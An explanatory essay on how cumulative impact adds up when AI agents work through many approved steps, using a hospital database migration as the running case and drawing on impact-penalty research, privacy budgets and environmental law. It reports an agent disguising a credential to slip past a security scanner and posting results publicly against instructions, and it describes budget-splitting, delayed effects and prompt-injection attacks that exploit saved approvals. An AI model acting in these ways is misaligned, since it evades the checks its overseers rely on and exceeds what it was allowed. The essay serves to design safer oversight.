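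### Changes too small to notice and sequences that look harmless

Reviewers can miss some harm because no single step contains a fault. On the review page for step 12, opening a patient's record took 2.1 seconds, up from 1.2 at the start, an increase of 0.075 seconds per step. If the time normally varies by 0.3 seconds from day to day, nobody comparing step 12 with step 11 would notice the increase. At that rate, by step 40 the changes would add 3 seconds every time a doctor opens a record.

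The earlier formula doesn't help here, because it treats each step as either faulty or sound. Reviewers have almost no chance of catching any one of these changes, and the changes are certain to add up. But at step 12, the entry for change since the start shows an increase of 0.9 seconds, three times the normal daily variation. This comparison is possible only if someone measured the opening time before step 1 and thought to include it.

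In other cases, each action looks acceptable but the combination is harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this happening with an internally tested model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, after a security scanner blocked its attempt to use a credential, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognize it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when people would never approve the overall result.

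OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

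This is a company's account of its own system, and it includes no catch rate or number of false alarms. The model also didn't always try the same thing again in repeated runs. The account is still good evidence that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because the model got past such a check. A hospital reviewer who sees only the latest five databases has a similar blind spot, although a step is much longer than a single action.

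The hospital could give a monitor the complete log of every step so far, including refused requests and failed attempts. Suppose the staff refuse the agent access to the pharmacy's accounts at step 9. At step 12 it changes a password that the pharmacy also uses, and at step 13 it asks to move the allergy records, which pharmacists rely on. Each event might have an ordinary explanation, but the staff should see all three together before deciding whether to approve step 13.

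## Renewing the budget and counting what has added up

Suppose the staff approve step 13 and every step after it, each for a good reason, and no step uses more than 5 units. The cumulative impact (the total change since the project began) can still reach 40 times the budget, or more, depending on how the staff renew the budget.

### What 40 budgets add up to

Write d for the measured distance between two states of the world, and s₀ to s₄₀ for the states at the start and after each step. If every step begins exactly where the last one ended, then:

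d(s₀, s₄₀) ≤ d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(s₃₉, s₄₀) ≤ 40 × 5 = 200

In general, K steps with a budget of B each limit the cumulative impact to K × B, so the limit grows with every approval. If the staff find more work for the agent after step 40, the limit reaches 250 units by step 50 and 500 by step 100.

Some systems renew the budget without human approval. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) describes a cleanup agent at Anthropic whose filter failed and matched every running job instead of a few. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds. A neighbouring team then capped deletions per hour, with an allowance that refills automatically. Malhotra estimates that a cap would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions. But with a cap of 30 an hour, an agent with the same fault could still delete 720 jobs in a day. The cap gives people time to notice the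 fault, and Malhotra's team also uses alerts on total activity to bring it to their attention.

The K × B limit depends on the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. AUP and relative reachability obey it as long as the goals or states they use stay fixed, but other plausible measures don't. Suppose the hospital squares each change so that large changes count for more. Five moves that each fill 2% of a disk score 4 each, or 20 in total, while the whole change of 10 points scores 100. A measure that ignores changes under 3 points would give the five moves a total of zero.

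The unit has to stay the same too. Designers sometimes divide the AUP penalty by what the agent could achieve if it did nothing, and this divisor grows as the agent gains abilities. If the staff let those abilities grow by 2% in each step, after 40 steps they would reach 1.02⁴⁰ ≈ 2.2 times their original level, a rise of about 121% rather than the 80% found by adding the percentages. At 5% a step, they would reach seven times that level. Turner's paperclip unit avoids this problem because it can never rise above its lowest value so far.

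The last condition is that every step begins where the previous one ended. In practice, the world keeps changing while the staff hold their review. If the meter runs only during steps, the correct limit is:

cumulative impact ≤ K × B + changes between steps

The step budgets put no limit on the changes between steps, and some of those changes may be the agent's doing.

### Turner's running total

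In Turner's 2018 design, the agent keeps a record, called PastImpacts, of the penalties from its earlier actions. Without this record, it would count only future penalties. Turner gives the example of pressing a button, which has a penalty of 0.1 and an expected gain of 0.5 in the task score. An agent without the record that kept getting unlucky would face the same attractive choice after every press and could keep pressing indefinitely.

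With the record, any plan that includes further action is charged all the past penalties, while a plan to do nothing from now on is charged none. Suppose the agent considers one press at a time. The first press scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. After four failures, PastImpacts is 0.4, so a fifth press scores 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, which is no better than stopping.

The agent can't avoid the total penalty by splitting its plan into smaller actions. To calculate the penalty for an action, it compares what it predicts would happen if it followed the plan until just before that action and then waited with what would happen if it took the action and then waited. Each comparison therefore starts where the previous one ended, like the distances between the hospital's steps, so the triangle inequality applies to each auxiliary goal.

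Suppose an agent plans to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. It could earn 10 points for some auxiliary goal if it did nothing, 8 after opening the door, 11 after walking and 9 after sitting down. The plan's penalty is |9 − 10| = 1 if it is treated as a single action, but |8 − 10| + |11 − 8| + |9 − 11| = 7 if it is treated as three.

Within one budget period, then, the agent gains nothing by splitting a change into smaller steps. Turner resets PastImpacts to zero at the end of each epoch, the period over which the agent plans. His example epoch lasts 100 years, so resets would be very rare. But the hospital in effect resets the total after every step, so a 12-unit change that exceeds any single budget can go through in steps of 5, 5 and 2 units.

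The staff want small steps to add up to a large change in the databases, but small steps can also add up to changes that nobody approved as a whole. Turner's agent has no incentive to plan such a sequence, because it considers only what it can achieve before the current epoch ends. That protection is weaker at the hospital if the staff give early steps credit for what they make possible later. It is also weaker if the agent is a language model that has read the 40-step plan, because the plan shows that more budgets are coming.

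### Delaying effects until after the reset

Impact shunting is Turner's term for delaying an effect until the epoch is over. Suppose the hospital agent saves a job on Thursday that will delete 50 old backups on Sunday. The staff review the step on Friday, when the backups are still there, and the next step starts on Monday, when the backups are gone. If nobody predicts past Friday, the deletion is missing from both readings. It is one of the changes between steps, which the budgets don't limit.

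Nobody has to intend this. The old copies from step 12 expired on a Friday simply because someone had chosen that date.

Turner lists the problem among the flaws in his design. As the end of an epoch approaches, the penalty covers less and less of the future, so an agent might wait until then to do something with lasting effects. This would seldom matter if an epoch lasted a century, but the hospital would have 40 epoch endings.

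Without epochs, the agent could measure impact over an unlimited period. Turner thinks the long-term impact of making a paperclip would then probably shrink to zero, and an agent whose impact unit is zero does nothing. If the agent instead always looked a fixed distance ahead, it might evaluate the same plan differently later.

Turner proposes a check called intent verification. Any action that does not improve the agent's prospects of achieving its task within the epoch, compared with doing nothing, gets a penalty of 1.01, which rules it out. Setting a timer to postpone an effect does not help move a database, so the check should forbid it. However, the check works only if actions are small. If one command both moves a database and schedules the deletion, it helps with the task and so passes the check. Turner expected intent verification to stop the tricks that people had found, but he did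 not prove it.

At each checkpoint, the hospital could list every scheduled job, expiry date and running program, and count their predicted effects against the budget for the step that created them. It could also wait for effects to appear before renewing the budget. If most appear within a week, waiting that long after each of 40 steps would take 40 weeks.

### A new baseline at every checkpoint

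One compromise described earlier compares each step with a world where the agent does nothing for the length of that step. Each step therefore gets a new baseline, which includes whatever the earlier steps changed.

Suppose the hospital could return to its old system in 4 hours when the project began, and each step adds 6 minutes to that time. A perfectly accurate meter shows 6 minutes at every checkpoint. The agent never breaks a rule that no step may add more than 10 minutes, but after 40 steps a return takes 8 hours.

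Adding up the readings gives the correct increase of 4 hours only if the agent's steps are all that changes. Suppose that after step 15, when a return takes 5.5 hours, the two technicians who know the old system leave because they no longer seem necessary. A return now takes 20 hours. Step 16 is measured from this new starting point, so its reading is still 6 minutes. By step 40, a return takes 22.5 hours, a true increase of 18.5 hours, but the readings still add up to 4.

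If the agent had never started, the technicians would presumably have stayed, so an initial inaction baseline would count the full 18.5 hours. The drift also makes it harder for the staff to refuse to continue. Going back would lose them half a day at step 5 and most of a day at step 30, even though no step looked serious.

### When the sum is correct but the cap is wrong

Adding up impacts correctly is not always enough. Suppose each database has three backups, and each backup has a 0.01 chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others. The agent removes two of them to save space. The impact measure is the increase in the chance that all remaining backups fail, and the staff cap the sum of these increases at 0.01.

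| Backups left | Chance that all of them fail | Increase from the latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000001 | – |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Both increases and their sum, 0.009999, are below the cap, which would stop only the removal of the last backup. Yet the chance of total failure is now 10,000 times what it was. If the agent does this for all 200 databases, with a separate cap for each, the expected number left without a working backup in a month rises from 0.0002 to 2.

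The staff could measure ratios instead. On a scale where a tenfold rise in risk counts as 1 unit, each removal uses 2 units, so a cap of 1 would block the first. But a rise from one in a trillion to one in ten billion would also use 2 units, so the agent might use up its budget on dangers that hardly matter. A simpler rule limits the risk itself. If the chance of losing every backup must stay below one in 100,000, the agent can't remove any of the three. But someone has to think of backups beforehand to write that rule, and one reason for measuring impact was to avoid having to list such things in advance.

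Adding predicted increases can greatly understate the total when two agents make their predictions separately. Suppose each proposes to remove a different backup and assumes that the other agent does nothing. Each predicts an increase of 0.000099, for a sum of 0.000198, but the actual increase from removing both backups is about 50 times that sum. The staff can avoid this error by approving one removal at a time and recalculating before the next.

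### Keeping the original baseline

One remedy for drift is to compare the world with the initial inaction baseline at every checkpoint. The staff should use only the latest reading, not the sum of all readings. A database moved in step 1 still counts at every later checkpoint, so if each step adds 5 units of change, the sum after 40 steps would be 5 + 10 + 15 + … + 200 = 4,100 units for 200 units of change. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post about tests of AUP, gives this repeated counting as a reason to prefer the stepwise baseline in an agent's penalty.

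The original baseline also encourages offsetting, as with the agent that put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. As a long project goes on, the agent has more changes to cancel.

Counting only irreversible changes avoided this problem in the gridworld tests, but Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty must use the stepwise baseline if it is also meant to cover reversible changes. At the hospital, counting only irreversible changes would leave out most of the agent's work, including a move that would take the staff weeks of effort to reverse.

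The comparison also becomes less meaningful with time. After a year, the staff would be comparing the real hospital with a guess about what it would be like if the project had never begun. Turner compares this to the widening gap between two lines that aren't parallel. He expects an agent with this baseline to become extremely clingy and keep trying to preserve opportunities from the old course of events.

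These drawbacks arise mainly when the agent tries to keep the reading low. The hospital could use the stepwise baseline in the agent's penalty and show the comparison with the original baseline only to the reviewers. An agent that could predict how the number affects their approval might still try to influence the number, but the incentive should be weaker.

### A cap that nobody renews

A lifetime cap limits total impact over the whole project, and reauthorization does not renew it. The staff might set it at 220 units, with 200 for the moves and 20 for everything else.

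Suppose each step turns out to need 6 units, 5 for the moves and 1 for side effects, and the staff raise the step budget to match. After step 36 the agent has used 216 units and moved 180 databases. The next step would bring the total to 222, so the agent must stop with 20 databases still in the old system. The staff can move those themselves, keep both systems, or raise the cap. If they raise the cap whenever it would stop the agent, it becomes another renewable budget, and Demski's warning about a series of small increases applies to it too.

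The hospital would have found the problem sooner with separate caps. It could give the agent a list of the 200 databases it may move and allow 20 units for side effects. At 1 unit per step, the side effects would reach their cap after step 20, with half the work left. If the staff order the moves so that every checkpoint is a safe place to stop, they can end the project there without leaving prescriptions and allergies in different systems.

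If the meter adds up every change, repairs also count towards the lifetime cap. The staff should therefore reserve enough units to reverse the latest step, and check before each step that the rest will get the agent to the next safe stopping point.

Someone has to set the cap before anyone knows how the project will go. Malhotra prefers limits that refill, partly because teams then don't have to keep requesting wider access. That seems reasonable for routine cleanup, since much of the work never ends. But the hospital's migration will end, and the hospital can estimate a total in advance because it knows how many databases it owns.

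### Penalties that depend on the final state

A different kind of penalty gives the same total however the agent divides its work. In *All’s Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) study what they call distance-impact penalties. Write d_t for the distance between the world and the baseline at time t. In Naiff and Goel's summary, the penalty for the next action is:

γd_(t+1) − d_t

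Here γ is the discount factor. The sum over T actions, each discounted for its delay, is γ^T × d_T − d₀, because the intermediate terms cancel (the sum "telescopes"). The agent starts at the baseline, so d₀ is 0 and only the discounted final distance remains.

In the following example, the agent sets up a temporary server over two steps and removes most of it in a third step. There is no discount, so γ is 1.

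| Step | Distance from the baseline at the end | Change during the step | Telescoping penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| Total | – | 20 | 4 |

Adding up the changes gives 20 units, although the world ends up only 4 units from the baseline. The telescoping total is 4, and it would still be 4 if the agent took 300 steps. The telescoping total suits plans that begin with a high-impact step, such as taking a database offline to copy it, because restoring the database cancels the penalty for taking it offline.

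The refund rewards the agent for undoing changes, so the offsetting problem returns. Harm that leaves no trace in the final reading also adds nothing to the total. If a database is offline for a day and doctors treat patients without their records, the total is the same as for a ten-minute outage, unless the measure includes what happened to the patients.

The discount can also make damage look smaller. With γ at 0.99, a final distance of 60 units after 200 actions gives a total of only about 8. If the hospital takes a new baseline at each checkpoint, the penalties telescope only within each step, which leaves the staff with 40 separate final distances, each of which may be as large as the budget.

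Griffin and colleagues tested these penalties in gridworlds and report that the penalties prevented side effects while letting agents finish their tasks. They also derive limits on how much a poorly chosen penalty can affect the best policy. The hospital would still need an external limit on temporary impact, because the telescoping total alone would permit any disturbance the agent later reversed.

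### One budget for every copy

Software agents are easy to copy. If the hospital runs ten copies and gives each one 5 units, the copies can together use 50 units before the first checkpoint. A shared budget would stop all ten once they had used 5 units between them.

The meter then has to identify which programs belong together. Malhotra points out that an agent that supplies its own name can use up one allowance and come back under a new name with a full one. At Anthropic, every request passes through a separate program called a proxy, which adds an identity that the agent can't change. Jobs that the agent starts carry the same identity, as do any jobs they start in turn. The work of any subagent whose requests pass through the proxy would then count against the original budget.

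*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a system that follows events across several agents. It records which messages, tool results and approvals may have influenced each action, and checks this history against a set of rules before the action runs. For example, a rule can block a protected operation unless the events leading up to it include an approval for the current session. A hospital could use such a record to trace every unit to the approval behind it. FORGE's guarantees apply only if it intercepts every relevant action and the rules correctly express what people want.

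Sharing a budget slows the work. One busy copy can use all 5 units while the other nine wait, and two copies may both try to use the last unit. The system therefore has to reserve units before a copy acts and return any it doesn't use. To handle cases like the backups, the system should also update the predicted effect of each waiting action whenever another copy finishes an action. The copies can still read and plan in parallel, but they would often have to take turns making changes.

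### Permissions that outlive their step

Even if the staff reset the impact budget to 5 units at every checkpoint, the agent can end up with more authority each time. If they let it change a pharmacy password in step 12 and never withdraw the permission, it can change the password again in step 30. This extra ability then counts as normal because it is part of the new baseline.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, measured how such permissions build up. They examined eight coding agents and found four that save approvals as rules for later use. For these four, they calculated a quantity called conditional history exposure, the share of actions that would require approval in a fresh system but run without it after h earlier tasks:

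CHE(h) = Pr[allowed after h tasks | not allowed in a fresh system]

They built up approvals from ordinary command-line tasks, then tested them on actions from other tasks.

| Agent | What a saved approval covers | Exposure after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | Commands that run the same program | 0.84 |
| Codex | Commands that begin in the same way | 0.12 |
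| OpenCode | The exact command | 0.11 |

Goose reached 1.00 after a single task. Gemini CLI went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two. Users had approved particular actions, but the software turned their approvals into much broader permissions.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this helps attackers, using 508 cases of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. They tested six language models under a system where approving a tool permitted any use of it. With no saved approvals, no attack succeeded. After 64 harmless tasks, the attack success rate was 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 27.9% for GPT-4.1, 23.7% for Qwen3-14B and 11.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rate stayed at or near zero for Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5, which almost never attempted the harmful action.

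Over 64 tasks, the share of GPT-4.1's harmful attempts that ran without a request for approval rose from zero to 99.5%. The rate of harmful attempts did not generally rise much across the models. For GPT-4.1, it went from 36.8% of cases at the start to 40.8% after 64 tasks.

The zero at the start makes fresh approvals look better than they would be in practice. The experiment counted an attack as successful only if it ran without a new approval request, so it did not test whether a person would have refused. A new request gives people a chance to stop an attack, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous requests.

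Narrower permissions helped a great deal. Success rates for the four vulnerable models fell to between 1.2% and 3.9% when a saved approval covered only the exact resource, and to zero when every approval expired with its task. The drawback of expiry is that people have to approve the same legitimate actions again in each new task, which means more requests and probably more approval fatigue.

Exact matching leaves some risk because the same command can later do something different. In 55 further cases with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, Zhang and colleagues left the approved action unchanged but altered its environment, for instance by replacing the program that a command runs. Saved approvals raised the success rate of these attacks by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

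They suggest tying each approval to the circumstances that made it acceptable and asking again if those change, though they leave open which circumstances a system needs to check. The hospital could let permission to run its copying script last for all 40 steps, as long as the script and the list of databases do not change. Permission to change a pharmacy password should end with the step that needed it.

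## What renewable budgets have done in data privacy and environmental permitting

In data privacy and environmental permitting, the total has kept growing even though each part stayed within its limit, a problem both fields had long before AI agents did. Companies that collect data under a privacy guarantee have to add up many small losses of privacy, and planning authorities have to decide whether many small developments amount to one large one.

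### How privacy losses add up

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a person from the data that person contributes. Software adds random noise to the data, and a number called epsilon (ε) measures the remaining privacy loss. A higher ε means less noise and weaker protection.

Suppose a phone reports whether its owner used a certain emoji today. To protect the owner, it sends the wrong answer with this probability:

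1 / (e^ε + 1)

With ε = 1, the phone sends the right answer 73% of the time and the wrong one 27% of the time. A "yes" is therefore about 2.7 times as likely from someone who used the emoji as from someone who didn't. This ratio is e^ε, where e is about 2.718, and it is the most that one answer can shift the odds. With ε = 2 the ratio is 7.4, and with ε = 16 it is about 8.9 million.

If the phone sends a second answer about the same fact, with fresh noise, and both answers are "yes", the ratio is 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.4. Because the ratios multiply, the epsilons add. This is the basic composition rule, which also covers answers about different facts:

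total ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

The sum is an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss is often smaller. Ten answers with ε = 1 each have a limit of 10, or a ratio of e¹⁰ (about 22,000), but an observer would see that ratio only if all ten answers agreed. A typical result, seven right answers and three wrong ones, gives a ratio of e⁴ (about 55), which is still enough to make a good guess about a fact that each answer alone hid fairly well.

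### Apple's daily allowance

In June 2016, Apple announced that it would use differential privacy for some of the data it collects from users' devices, but it didn't publish the values of ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the values by decompiling the Mac software, changing its settings and examining the files it prepared for Apple's servers (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

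Each record, such as one emoji or one new word, had an ε of 1 or 2, which is normal in the research literature. But the software could send several records a day:

| Type of data | ε per record | Records allowed per day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | – | 14 | 16 |

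The Mac software didn't yet seem to collect links into apps, so the real maximum was 6 a day on a Mac. It was 14 on an iPhone, which had slightly different settings.

The software added another day's allowance every 24 hours, so after ten days the settings permitted a total loss of up to 160. For the data the devices actually collected, the ten-day totals were 60 on a Mac and 140 on an iPhone. Unused allowance also carried over. Someone who typed no emojis for 20 days would have a balance of 20. If they then typed two emojis in each of ten languages, the software would send ten that day and the other ten the next.

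This is the K × B limit with daily renewal and no lifetime cap. Tang and colleagues wanted Apple to set sensible limits on privacy loss per day and over a device's lifetime, publish the rate of loss, and let users adjust it.

Apple had protected individual records quite carefully. If someone changed the settings to give a record an ε above 2, the software used 1 instead and in effect held the record back. The running balance was easier to change, since anyone with full administrator access to the computer could edit it. Twice in six months, the researchers also saw the balance jump up for no reason they could find.

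The daily allowance grew as well. Between two versions of the Mac software, Apple raised the number of new words from one a day to two. In a test version of iOS 11, it raised the emoji limit from one record a day with an ε of 1 to as many as ten with an ε of 2, so the daily maximum for emojis rose from 1 to 20. New data about websites visited in Safari added at least another 10. Together, the emoji and Safari changes added at least 29 a day, almost twice the original total of 16. Tang and colleagues warned that Apple could weaken its guarantee in this way without users' knowledge or consent. This resembles what Demski feared would happen to Turner's N.

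At the time, Apple had said publicly about the budget only that it restricted the number of submissions in a period, attached no identifiers, and periodically deleted the data from its servers. The sum applies when someone can link all of a person's records. If Apple can't tell which records came from the same phone, combining ten days of them is much harder. Tang and colleagues left open how much protection this adds. So the figure of 160 describes what the software permitted, and Apple may have learned far less about any one person.

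### Splitting a project to stay under a threshold

Environmental law often requires an assessment of a project's effects before the authorities approve it. Lawmakers may set a size threshold to exempt small projects. If the threshold for peat cutting is 50 hectares, a company that wants to strip 120 hectares of a bog needs an assessment. Three companies that strip 40 hectares each do not, although the bog loses the same 120 hectares. A single company could also start with 40 hectares without an assessment and expand later.

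Ireland had thresholds like this. A 1985 EU directive requires an assessment before consent for any project likely to have significant environmental effects because of its nature, size or location. The directive lets each country set its own thresholds for some types of project. Ireland chose 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests (lowered from 200), and 100 for reclaiming land for another use.

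The forestry rule partly guarded against splitting by adding together adjacent areas planted by or for the same applicant within the previous three years. But several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares side by side, and land planted more than three years earlier was not counted. An AI agent's budget has the same two gaps if it counts each copy of the agent separately or leaves out earlier steps.

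The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Ireland to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judgment, *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), describes two of the Commission's examples in detail.

At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, a peat company began work in 1994 without an environmental assessment because its site was smaller than 50 hectares. The site had already grown past 50 hectares when someone first asked, in 1996, whether the work needed an assessment. The Irish authorities had recognised the area's scientific value in 1983, and in 1996 the EU approved a grant of 344,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) to preserve its bogs.

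The Burren in County Clare is a large area of limestone pavement with rare plants and many archaeological remains. A survey found 59 new reclamation sites there, covering 256 hectares in total. The average site was just over 4 hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold. Ireland argued that the cleared land was not significant because it made up less than 1% of the Burren's roughly 30,000 hectares. The Court disagreed and held that the clearances together were likely to have significant effects. They had destroyed part of the pavement, along with vegetation and archaeological remains, and no assessment had been carried out.

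Ireland also argued that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds, and that EU law had required countries to consider cumulative effects only since a new directive in 1997. The CJEU answered that a defect in the wording of the rules was enough, because the directive is meant to prevent harm. It ruled that a country may not set thresholds by size alone and must prevent developers from avoiding the law by splitting projects. A country may exempt a whole class of small projects only if all of them, viewed together, are unlikely to have significant effects.

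The Commission lost the part of its case about intensive sheep farming, which it said was degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The Court accepted that the growth of sheep farming might harm the environment, but the Commission had not shown that it was a "project" under the directive. A rule about adding projects together applies only to changes that someone classifies as projects.

EU law requires more than a study for protected nature sites. In a later judgment, the CJEU (2007) held that authorities must examine a project's effects on such a site "in combination with other plans or projects". Authorities may approve the project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site's integrity will stay intact. This rule limits the site's final condition, much as the hospital could limit the total risk of losing every backup instead of capping each increase.

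Ireland changed its legislation after the 1999 ruling, but the European Commission announced in its *June infringements package* (2026) that it was taking Ireland back to the Court because enforcement had not followed. By then, Ireland had halted cutting by the state peat company, and its national environment agency had acted against private commercial sites of more than 50 hectares. Significant cutting continued without planning permission or assessment, especially on smaller sites, and local authorities were not stopping it. According to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court* (2026), sites over 50 hectares also need a licence from the national agency. So the 50-hectare threshold that the Court rejected for assessments in 1999 still separates the sites that get close attention from those that do not.

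### The narrower American rule

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or approve them. The law is purely procedural, so an agency that has properly studied the damage can still approve the project unless another law forbids it.

In 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed what these studies must cover. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that a group of Utah counties wanted to build from the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. In a study of more than 3,600 pages, the federal railway regulator noted that the line could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse those effects. An appeals court threw out the study and the railway's approval in 2023 because it found the effects reasonably foreseeable.

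The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). All eight justices who took part agreed on the result. The Court held that an agency does not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if those effects are foreseeable. This applies particularly when the agency has no authority over those projects. The agency must still consider its own project's later or distant effects, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downriver.

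The Court recognised that it can be unclear whether connected projects that are close together count as one project, such as a ski resort and homes built next to it at the same time. Judges should accept any reasonable answer the agency gives, so the agency has considerable control over how much impact it has to add up.

The Court's main practical argument was delay. The regulator approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the Court ruled in May 2025. The majority blamed demanding court reviews for longer studies, higher costs and fewer projects. Ireland had similarly argued that the cost of assessing very small peat plots would end traditional turf cutting. A proposal for a full review of cumulative impact at every checkpoint would face the same objection.

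The government narrowed the rules too. Since 1978, federal agencies had followed common regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. The council removed all of them by an interim rule in February 2025 and made the removal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Agencies now work mainly from their own procedures. According to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the council issued non-binding guidance in September 2025 telling agencies to consider only the "proposed action at hand".

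The European and American approaches could lead to different reviews at the hospital. Suppose moving the databases makes it easy for the pharmacy to install its own ordering agent next year. Under a rule like the one in *Seven County*, the staff who review the migration could leave out the pharmacy's agent because another department will decide on it later. If the pharmacy's review also left out the migration agent, nobody would examine the two agents together. Under the CJEU's approach to protected sites, each review would have to consider the effects of both agents on patients' records.

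### What carries over to AI agents

Privacy loss has an agreed unit, ε. An ε of 1 puts the same limit on how much one person's data can shift the odds of any result, whether the data concern emojis or illnesses. A unit of AUP depends on the designer's choices, so 5 units at one hospital may be very different from 5 units at another. Even with ε as an agreed unit, a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, as NIST, the US standards institute, has acknowledged. In 2025 it published guidelines to help organizations judge vendors' claims.

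Privacy loss is also easier to add up than an agent's impact. It occurs when a record leaves the phone, so software that counts every outgoing record can calculate an upper limit on the total loss. A job scheduled by a hospital agent, however, can keep changing things after impact measurement has stopped. Some impact measures have a valid addition rule, but it covers only the changes they measure, and no theorem derives a limit on harm to patients from a sum of AUP penalties.

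Apple had the better unit and the better addition rule, but its software still allowed the total to grow without limit. Even a perfect impact measure would therefore not remove the need for a lifetime cap. The comparison is weaker for human approval because Apple's allowance refilled automatically on a schedule, so we can't tell from this case whether a person who saw the running total each morning would have stopped at 160.

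Environmental assessment is more like the hospital's situation, because it has no common unit for measuring a lost orchid, a drained bog and a ruined field wall. Hectares and the number of databases moved are both easy to count, but neither is a good guide to damage. The CJEU suggested several thresholds that depend on a project's nature and location. Similarly, the hospital could let the agent move five archives of old invoices in one step, but only one allergy database.

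The Irish cases are another reason to meter the hospital's systems instead of each agent. One running total for the pharmacy's systems would also include changes from earlier projects. The staff would still need to judge whether the total was acceptable. In the Burren, Ireland and the Court considered the same 256 hectares but disagreed about whether the loss was significant.

These legal cases come from disputes that reached a court, so they show that splitting can defeat a threshold but not how often it does. They also moved slowly. Ireland was supposed to apply the directive from July 1988, and the Court found its thresholds unlawful 11 years later. Stripping a bog takes years, but the faulty cleanup agent at Anthropic did its damage in under two minutes, so a hospital would need its rules for adding up changes running in software before the agent starts work.

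## Judging whether the checkpoints add safety or only delay

If each review takes two working days, 40 steps need 80 working days of review. Even with good rules for adding up changes, the hospital's staff have to decide whether the reviews add enough safety to justify that delay. They can start by asking how a checkpoint would prevent a particular harm.

### A test for useful delay

A checkpoint can prevent harm if:

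- the harm becomes visible before it becomes irreversible
- the reviewers recognize it
- they are able and willing to stop

The staff can check the timing of reviews by counting days. Suppose the agent garbles some drug doses when it moves a database. The pharmacists would notice about three working days after the move, and the old copy expires after ten. A review takes two days, so it has to begin between day 3 and day 8. If the agent works for one day between reviews, a review begins every three days, and at least one always falls within that five-day window. If it works for four days between reviews, a review begins only every six days, and the staff would lose some of the garbled databases for good. Keeping the old copies for 30 days would solve this without adding checkpoints.

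Some harm can't be undone by the time a step is reviewed. OpenAI told the long-running model described earlier to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the model followed a public contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. A review at the end of the step could not have made the method secret again. To prevent this kind of harm, a person or an automated check has to stop the agent before it publishes something or deletes the only copy of a file.

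In the experiments described earlier, people struggled to recognise danger and missed most of the planted examples. Whether reviewers can stop the work depends partly on the hospital's own rules. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, a Polish report on work by the AI ethics researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, lists some practical questions: whether reviewers have time to check, whether they may dispute a result when this delays the task, and whether they regularly practise the work without AI. Practice matters because a reviewer who has watched a system succeed for months may have lost the skill to take over when it fails. The researchers suggest that reviewers write down their reasons and assumptions before approving anything important.

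A checkpoint prevents a harm only if all the conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose 80% of serious faults show up in time, reviewers recognize half of those, and they stop the agent in 90% of the cases they recognize. The checkpoint then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of serious faults. If reviewers stopped the agent every time they recognized a fault, this would rise only to 40%, but if they recognized 80% of the faults that show up in time, it would rise to about 58%.

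The hospital would need records to estimate these numbers. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, asks for evidence of where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if people rarely intervene. A low intervention rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent makes few mistakes, that it behaves well because it expects a review, or that the reviewers aren't checking the agent's work.

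### Three agents

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may make an honest mistake, be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, follow instructions an attacker planted in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, although it tests every model for this. The value of a checkpoint depends heavily on which of these problems the hospital's agent has.

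An agent that makes honest mistakes might think a database is a test copy when the wards are using it. It has no reason to hide the error, and the log will probably show what it did. A checkpoint works well in this case if the staff have kept old copies of the database.

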